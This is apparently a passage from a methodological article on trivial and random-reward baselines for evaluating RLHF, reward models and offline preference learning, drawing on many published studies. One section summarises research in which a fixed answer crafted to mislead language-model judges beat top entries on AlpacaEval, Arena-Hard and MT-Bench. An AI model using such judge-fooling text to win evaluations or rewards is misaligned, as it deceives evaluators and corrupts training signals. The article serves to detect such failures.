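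If the reward is constant, only the penalty matters, and the best policy is the starting model. Evaluating that model therefore provides the zero-reward baseline that many experiments on control tasks lack, without any further training. A constant reward also cannot act as an alive bonus, because the reward model scores each answer once, however long it is. The trivial and nearly trivial rewards worth testing are those that vary between answers, such as random numbers or a surface feature like length.

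### Rewarding length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on how an answer's length compares with a target $L$, which is set above the starting model's average length. With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1.

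The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated good and bad replies. Twelve simulated judges, all built on OpenAI's models, then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model.

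| Source of the answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training on length only, without the penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first two rows do not clearly differ.

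Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges themselves may favour long answers. This could explain the whole result on Stack, where picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model does almost as well as training on length. It is a weaker explanation for WebGPT, where those longest answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model seems to be part of the reason the trained model did better. On RLCD, removing the penalty lengthened the answers from 98 to 163 tokens and cut the win rate to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours adding descriptive detail over repetitive padding, which would take the model far from its starting point.

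The learned rewards captured more than length. On RLCD, the reward model agreed with 80% of the labels, while always choosing the longer answer agrees with 63.1%. Yet training on the reward model and training on length alone produced equally good models. Among answers of similar length, reward rose by only 27% of the overall increase on RLCD and 53% on Stack. On WebGPT the figure was 2%, but few of the trained model's answers were short enough to compare with the starting model's. With a stronger penalty, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

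Removing preference pairs from the Stack data until longer answers no longer had an advantage lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. The language model trained with this reward model still beat the one trained with the original in 57% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. The same treatment made the trained language model worse on RLCD, where the reward stayed strongly correlated with length.

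### A fixed answer that wins comparisons

Language models also act as judges on public benchmarks. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested three of these benchmarks with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction. The null model is a trivial policy rather than a trivial reward, and it requires no training.

Ordinary fixed answers failed. Texts that merely claimed to be accurate and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. But one text, which the researchers had constructed specifically to mislead the judge, beat the best verified entries of the time:

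| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Best verified entry |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers did not need to see the benchmarks' instructions to build the text. On AlpacaEval, its unadjusted win rate was 76.9%. The adjustment meant to stop long answers from winning raised that rate because the text was short.

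Zheng and colleagues found this answer through a deliberate search that used the judge's responses, so their result does not suggest that the ordinary models on these leaderboards won with irrelevant answers. But it does mean that a win rate alone cannot establish that a model answered the questions. The risk is greater when the same judge also supplies the training reward, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever the judge scores highly. Reading a sample of the winning answers would reveal a failure this obvious.

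### Coin flips as a reward for mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a language model can train with that check as the true reward, without a reward model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with progressively worse substitutes and trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo2 families.

They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each question and gives each answer a reward, here 0 or 1. It then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and improved with every reward:

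| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the starting model often gives | 24.1 |
| A successful coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Coin-flip rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. With the starting model as the lowest baseline and coin flips as the best uninformative one, Shin and colleagues' formula gives a degradation of 7.7/29.1, or 26%. The task would therefore pass their 20% threshold, even though random rewards produce most of the improvement.

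The wrong-answer reward credits one specific wrong answer rather than every error, so it is not the true reward negated. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the correct one, so the reward still favours reasoning that is mostly sound.

Unlike the Qwen models, Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also reran two published training methods, one that rewards the model's own majority answer and one that uses a single training example. Both worked as well as the true reward on Qwen models but often had no effect on the others. A researcher who tested them only on Qwen could easily credit the gains to the proposed reward.

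### Clipping, code and memorised problems

It is not obvious why a coin-flip reward should help, since it penalises correct answers as often as it favours them, even if most answers are correct.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can change a token's probability before the model generates new answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, the average update pushes the token back whenever it crosses either one. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect this token, so on average its probability rises, and training reinforces what the model already does with high confidence.

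When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards did not reproduce the improvement within 650 steps. They also report that runs without clipping vary widely between random seeds and that some improve by chance, which makes this evidence less clear.

Training could reinforce habits such as writing Python code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, although the model could not run it. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Without any training, forcing the model to begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues state in the 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains do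 not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500 but attribute it to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training text. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

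They then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and the negated reward quickly ruined its performance. A good test should separate correct rewards from random and wrong ones in this way, but this one does not isolate contamination, because the new problems also require a different skill. The researchers also gave partial credit for answers close to the correct number, since exact answers were too rare to train on.

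On the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the pattern is consistent with the models having seen the 2024 problems in training.

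Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, a fixed set of markers around each question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already achieved without the template. In a companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results, argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

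Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which does not by itself improve performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of Qwen cannot fully explain such gains. Their models include distilled variants, which learned from another model's output, and this may partly explain why their results differ from earlier ones on Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) returns to memorisation and reports that particular layers of the network cause the switch from reasoning to recall.

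The explanations are partly compatible. Clipping could explain how random rewards reinforce confident answers, while memorised solutions and a habit of writing code could both help explain why those answers are often right. Experimenters can use a random-reward run to detect the problem without knowing which explanation is correct.

### Pairs that a preference for style cannot pass

Training a language model on every reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers also test reward models directly on fixed sets of answers. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher. If the better answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, a reward for length or formatting will pass many items.

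*RM-Bench* (2024) addresses this by separating correctness from style. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the design, each of about 1,330 prompts comes with three correct and three incorrect answers. Each group contains a concise answer, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A reward that depends only on style, and always prefers the more elaborate one, would do as follows:

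| Style of the correct answer | Comparisons per prompt | Accuracy of a style-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| More elaborate than the incorrect one ("easy") | 3 | 100% |
| The same ("normal") | 3 | 50%, by guessing |
| Plainer ("hard") | 3 | 0% |

A reward that judges only style averages exactly 50%, for the same reason that a trivial reward averages zero over the clockwise and counter-clockwise maze tasks. Results on the hard comparisons should still be reported separately, because a reward model that scores 95%, 80% and 35% on the easy, normal and hard comparisons averages a respectable 70% even though style misleads it in most of the hard cases. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong response.

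*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score a reward model can get by guessing. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six categories, and all but one category offer one good answer and three bad ones. In those five categories, random scores pick the good answer 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two answers. *RewardBench 2* also uses new prompts collected from people, whereas most other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that later score the trained model. With shared prompts, a reward model could seem to predict the trained model's results merely because both tests contain the same questions.

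Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but much of the drop could come from the extra bad answers rather than from harder questions. RewardBench 2 requires a model to score a good answer above three bad ones instead of one. A model that scores the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Its errors are probably correlated, so the extra bad answers would lower its score by less than 17 points.

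### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained model?

Even if reward models can't score well on a benchmark by relying on surface features, the benchmark can still fail to identify the ones that train the best language models. Researchers check this by using several reward models in reinforcement learning or in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They then compare the results with the benchmark's ranking.

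*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. The newer benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 both report a strong positive correlation between their own scores and downstream results, but some of this evidence is limited.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. The correlations for two rival benchmarks are at most 0.14. All the reported values are possible with a ranking of six models, which suggests that only six were compared. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the 0.37 could be due to chance.

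The outcome used to check a benchmark also matters. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, had reward models choose among 16 answers and scored the chosen ones with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text. The paper describes BERTScore as a surface-level metric that does not fully capture whether an answer is therapeutically appropriate. A reward model that favours the reference texts' style might therefore do well on both the benchmark and this check.

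*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, correlated only weakly with the quality of the language models trained with them (r = 0.37). A score that also requires sound reasoning correlated much more strongly (r = 0.95). The accuracy scores all lie between 73% and 76%, and differences that small can easily be noise, which may explain part of the contrast. The comparison also includes reward models trained with the paper's own method, so an independent test would be useful.

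### Which baselines to run

These results support running a random-reward baseline and a surface-feature baseline on several model families before crediting a gain to the reward. The runs should differ only in their reward, and the random baseline needs several seeds. The obvious surface feature to test is length for chat and the requested answer format for mathematics. The starting model should be given the best available prompt, because otherwise training can appear to add an ability that a different prompt would have revealed.

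The model families should include at least one that improves with correct rewards but not with random ones. OLMo2 met this condition in Shao and colleagues' experiments, and its training data are public, so researchers can search them for leaked test problems.

Baselines for fixed benchmarks need no training. Alongside the reward models' scores, developers can report how often the longest or most heavily formatted answer is the right one. For an automatic judge, they can submit a few fixed answers and check that these lose.

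## What these design choices cost in realism

Engineers rarely want a robot to depend on its reward alone. They record competent operators, stop a run when it goes wrong, and use anything else that helps the robot do its task. Researchers studying reward learning have to remove these aids, but people who plan to deploy the robot have good reason to keep them and to prefer an algorithm that uses them well.

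### The case for leaving the goal in the data

Li and colleagues point out that real recordings are usually biased towards good behaviour. In robotics and healthcare, where mistakes can do serious harm, only qualified operators collect data, or someone intervenes before a failure. In tasks with a goal, recording normally stops if the agent has not reached it within a time limit. Pessimism keeps an offline agent close to the recorded behaviour, so it can behave well even with a wrong reward.

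Offline reinforcement learning has been called "doubly robust". If an algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data cover what the best policy does, it learns a nearly optimal policy as long as either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. This helps practitioners, but a tester who sees a success cannot tell whether the reward or the data produced it. A bad score is more informative because, under the same assumptions, it means that the reward was wrong and the data did not make up for it.

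Li and colleagues tested this robustness on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, with data that a robotics company might plausibly have. Each of 15 tasks came with 110 recordings, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added. Even when trained on zero, random or negated rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally reached new goals at least as often as a cloned policy. Cloning was a strong competitor, and on many tasks it beat offline algorithms trained on the true reward.

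In a second experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost from a safety benchmark's datasets, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised algorithm for each task and mostly incurred low costs, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the ethical argument behind them is strong. A developer cannot harm patients to collect examples for training a medical system to avoid harm. In such fields, developers might not be allowed to collect the examples of bad behaviour that an isolating test needs.

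They also warn that the bias in the data can run against what the user wants, so that even the right reward does not lead to the right behaviour. Suppose a delivery firm wants its vans to stay below 40 km/h near schools, but no driver in its recordings went slower than 50. An agent that stays within the recordings will drive at 50 or more, however well its reward penalises speed. Li and colleagues similarly worry that an offline agent may reproduce social biases, such as those about gender or race, and that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct them. They ask dataset builders to document how they collected and cleaned the data. A run with the true reward can reveal the problem, because its score stays low.

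Shin and colleagues and Li and colleagues differ less on benchmarking than on which data are desirable. Li and colleagues also recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. Shin and colleagues favour varied data because the reward matters there. Li and colleagues caution that, for the same reason, varied data can hurt a practitioner who lacks a good reward. An isolating test therefore measures a method in the situation where a bad reward does the most damage, which a careful practitioner would try to avoid.

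### What each design choice gives up

Random recordings are the hardest to defend as realistic. In Flow-Merge-Random, one of the five tasks that Shin and colleagues kept, the recorded controller directs merging traffic at random, which no road authority would allow. Replay data are unrealistic in a less obvious way. Choi and colleagues produced theirs by training online agents on the true reward, but a firm that needs preference learning because it has no reward function could not train such agents.

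Multi-task data reduce realism much less. Shin and colleagues argue that people often collect data for a different purpose from the one a later user has in mind. A warehouse robot's logs, for example, would contain trips to hundreds of shelves, and a tester can use them unchanged and pick any shelf as the goal.

Fixed-length episodes waste the teacher's time as well as simulation time. If a hopper falls at step 20 of a 1,000-step episode, about 98% of the possible 50-step clips start after the fall. A teacher comparing two random clips from such episodes would see only a fallen hopper in both about 96% of the time. Fixed-length episodes can also produce situations that are impossible on hardware. In Shin and colleagues' modified CartPole, the cart can leave the visible track, whereas a physical cart would hit the end of its rail.

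Dense scripted rewards, which score every step, let a simulated teacher make distinctions that a person could not see. Choi and colleagues' teacher normally called two segments equal if their total rewards differed by less than 12.5. When they raised this threshold to 25, their ranked-list method, LiRE, did only about as well on button-press-topdown as a reward model that used the same formula without ranked lists. The lists had helped because the teacher could tell similar segments apart, so they might help less with a person who sees more ties.

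An open-ended goal, such as patrolling a room, is more like a real request than maximising forward speed, but there is no agreed way to score it. Any formula written afterwards favours one interpretation of the request. For instance, the orbit reward $x\,v_y - y\,v_x$ gives a robot circling at radius $\rho$ and speed $v$ a reward of $\rho v$ per step. A robot circling at radius 2 therefore gets twice as much reward as one circling at radius 1 at the same speed, although a user might be equally happy with both. One alternative is to show people the trained agent next to a zero-reward agent, without saying which is which, and ask which one does what the user requested.

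The usual way of simulating labeling mistakes also makes these tests too easy. Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of labels, each independently of the others. LiRE held up better than the model without ranked lists, and on lever-pull it did better with 30% of its labels flipped than that model did with none. A person's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern. Someone who always prefers the faster-looking arm, whether or not it pulls the lever, will repeat that mistake in every similar comparison.

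Patterns in a teacher's mistakes could matter more for LiRE than for other methods. LiRE assumes that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which Choi and colleagues admit may not always hold. It places each segment by binary search, so one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong part of the list and reverse many of the implied training pairs. If the teacher keeps making the same kind of mistake, similar segments could all end up in the wrong place.

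### What human labels have shown

Shin and colleagues ran a small pilot in which six people each compared 100 pairs of clips to teach an agent a goal in Maze2D-Medium. The agent learned from 15 of the answers. With all six people's answers pooled, the agent scored 122.6 when it learned from pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, and 134.6 with the true reward. An untrained policy had scored 44.8 on this maze, and the trivial rewards had led to lower scores, so the agent must have learned where to go from the participants' answers.

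These scores also allow a rough comparison with the scripted teacher. On a scale where the untrained policy scores 0 and the true reward 100, the pilot's 122.6 becomes 86.6. The scripted teacher led to 86.4 with the same pair-selection method and number of comparisons. With randomly chosen pairs, people's comparisons led to 86.5 and the script's to 71.6, but one poor scripted run out of three probably explains most of that difference, since the interquartile mean of the same scripted runs is 90.6.

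The pilot does not show that choosing pairs by disagreement helps, although Shin and colleagues call it the best method. On the pooled labels, random pairs scored 122.5, 0.1 less than pairs chosen by disagreement, and they did slightly better on average when the agent learned from one person at a time. The participants also taught an agent to orbit the open maze, and all six succeeded, judging by the drawn paths. Both goals are easy to see in a clip, so people had little reason to label clips differently than a script would.

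Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared human labels with scripted ones on more tasks. For the running tasks they used human labels that other researchers had released in 2023, and for the robot-arm tasks they recruited four people without a robotics background. Their method, VOTP, starts from ten labelled pairs. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a vector, and VOTP uses the similarities between these vectors to label thousands more pairs.

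The table lists their results beside those of IQL agents trained on the true reward and on trivial rewards, which they report separately. The D4RL rows show normalised scores, and the robot-arm rows show success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Zero or random reward, whichever is higher | Scripted labels | Human labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 67.8 | 105.7 | 109.3 | 104.5 |
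| Walker2d-Medium-Replay | 47.3 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Walker2d-Medium-Expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 | 109.9 |
| door-open | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| drawer-open | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| plate-slide | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| sweep-into | 48.8 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 |
| Average | 60.5 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 81.6 |

The paper's text refers to six datasets, but the results cover seven, and the averages of 78.6 and 75.5 are correct for seven. The rows for plate-slide and sweep-into look partly duplicated. They have the same scripted score and the same standard deviations, 5.4 for scripted labels and 11.3 for human ones. The main results also give 57.6 for both tasks, but with a standard deviation of 7.4 for sweep-into, so someone probably copied the deviations from one row to the other. If that is the only error, the averages are unaffected.

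The average score with human labels is 96% of the average with scripted labels, but its lead over the trivial rewards is only about 82% as large. The two Walker2d datasets account for the whole drop. On the other five, the averages are 75.2 with scripted labels and 75.6 with human labels. On Walker2d-Medium-Expert, human labels led to a lower score than a reward of zero. The gap is about twice its standard error over five runs, so it may be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that the labels helped there.

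The small overall difference is weaker evidence for scripted teachers than it looks, because only ten answers per dataset come from the teacher and VOTP generates the rest. If people disagreed with the script on one pair in ten, the two sets of answers would differ by about one label. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which scripted and expert labels often disagreed. A comparison based on ten answers would mostly miss such disagreement.

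Scripted labels do not always work better than human ones. On Hopper-Medium-Replay, Luu and colleagues found scripted labels ineffective for the methods they compared, even in large numbers, so they used human labels in their main results. VOTP scored 91.1 on this dataset, compared with 87.5 for the true reward and 48.2 for the better trivial reward. However, they also trained a reference agent with scripted labels in place of VOTP's automatic ones, and it scored 91.3, so scripted labels must have worked on this dataset in at least one setup.

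Choi and colleagues also tested LiRE with human labels and report that it remained effective. This result supports LiRE, which assumes consistent preferences, but does not show which kinds of inconsistency it can tolerate.

The largest of these efforts is Uni-RLHF, a labelling platform with crowdsourced feedback on 30 tasks, totalling about 15 million steps. Yuan and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks rely on scripted teachers and so assume an unbiased expert who never tires, though they acknowledge that B-Pref simulates irrational teachers. Crowd workers can be unreliable and confused, so the project filters their answers. The platform also accepts other kinds of feedback, including ratings of single clips, comparisons on separate qualities such as speed and posture, and marks on important moments in a long task.

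Yuan and colleagues report that agents trained on this feedback can compete with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. How much this result reveals about the labels depends on the recorded data. The platform supports D4RL's Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah data, and on some of these datasets an agent does well without any reward. The crowdsourced datasets therefore need zero-reward runs as much as the scripted ones do.

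Stored human labels make experiments repeatable, which matters because, as Yuan and colleagues note, results can vary a lot with the setup and the number of annotators. But the labels cover only questions that annotators have already been asked. LiRE chooses each comparison based on the previous answer, so a stored set of unrelated pairs cannot replace a live annotator.

### Pairing an isolating test with a realistic one

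A researcher can run both kinds of test and report trivial-reward scores for both. The isolating test shows whether the method inferred the goal, while the realistic test shows whether the learned reward adds anything to the kind of data a user is likely to have.

Existing results allow a rough test of this idea. Two robot-arm tasks appear in both Choi and colleagues' replay data and Luu and colleagues' experiments, which used recordings that Hejna and colleagues released in 2024. Neither dataset comes from human operators, but the 2024 recordings can stand in for competent data because a policy that simply copies them opens the drawer 61.5% of the time. Choi's and Luu's groups both trained their agents with IQL and tested LiRE.

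| Task and recordings | Better trivial reward | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| sweep-into, isolating (500 labels) | 24.7 | 49.1 | 78.8 |
| sweep-into, competent (10 labels) | 48.8 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| drawer-open, isolating (500 labels) | 25.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| drawer-open, competent (10 labels) | 61.0 | 70.0 | 83.2 |

On sweep-into, LiRE scores higher with ten labels than with 500. But a trivial reward scores 48.8 on the competent recordings without any labels. LiRE improves on the trivial reward by 15.2 points there, compared with 24.4 on the isolating data. We can't tell from these results how good LiRE is, because the number of labels changed along with the recordings, but they show that either row would be misleading without its trivial-reward score.

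When a method clearly beats the trivial rewards on the isolating test but not on the realistic one, the true reward's score on the realistic data can help explain why. If the true reward scores no better than the trivial ones, either the recordings already supply the goal or the algorithm cannot improve on them. The user could then skip labelling for this task, but would need the method when the goal changes. If the true reward does better, a good reward would have helped and the method failed to learn one. A likely cause is that all the clips in competent data look good, so the teacher finds it hard to choose between them. The true reward did better on Walker2d-Medium-Expert with human labels, scoring 109.9 against 100.7 for a reward of zero and 90.8 for VOTP.

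The opposite result, a gain on the realistic test only, suggests that the learned reward improves behaviour that is already competent but does not define the task. For example, a reward that only favours faster driving would pick out the best drivers in recordings where everyone stays on the road, but it would fail if the recordings included cars speeding across fields. Such a reward may be good enough for a product that trains only on the first kind of data, but it does not show that the method learned what the user wants. Here too, the true reward needs to be tested on the isolating data, because if it also fails there, the recordings or the algorithm are at fault.

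In a third pattern, a method fails the isolating test and scores high on the realistic one, but no higher than a reward of zero does. These results don't conflict, because neither gives any reason to credit the preferences for the method's performance. The high score is still good news for someone who wants to deploy that policy, and it is the kind of robustness that Li and colleagues value.

The two tests are easiest to compare if they differ only in their data. An experimenter could start with one varied set of full-length recordings and use all of it for the isolating test. The realistic test would use only the competent runs, each cut at its first failure. The experimenter would then reduce the larger set until both have the same number of steps. The body, the goal, the algorithm and the number of labels would stay the same. This requires no extra data collection but roughly doubles the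 number of training runs.

Using a script to label the isolating test and people to label the realistic one saves money, but a difference in results could then come from either the labels or the recordings. Running the scripted teacher on the realistic data as well separates these two causes and takes only computing time.

Tests on physical robots need the trivial baselines too. Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real arm that had to lift a banana. They used five human comparisons and recordings of a person steering the arm by keyboard, about half of them successful. VOTP succeeded in eight attempts out of ten, the plain reward model in five and a cloned policy in two. The difference between eight and five successes could easily be chance. The cloned policy is a reasonable substitute for the missing zero-reward run, because IQL with a reward of zero scored within six points of cloning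 on all eight simulated datasets. It cannot replace a random-reward run, because random rewards did much better than cloning on some of the walking and hopping data. An experimenter with time for one more set of attempts on the arm should therefore use it to test a random reward.
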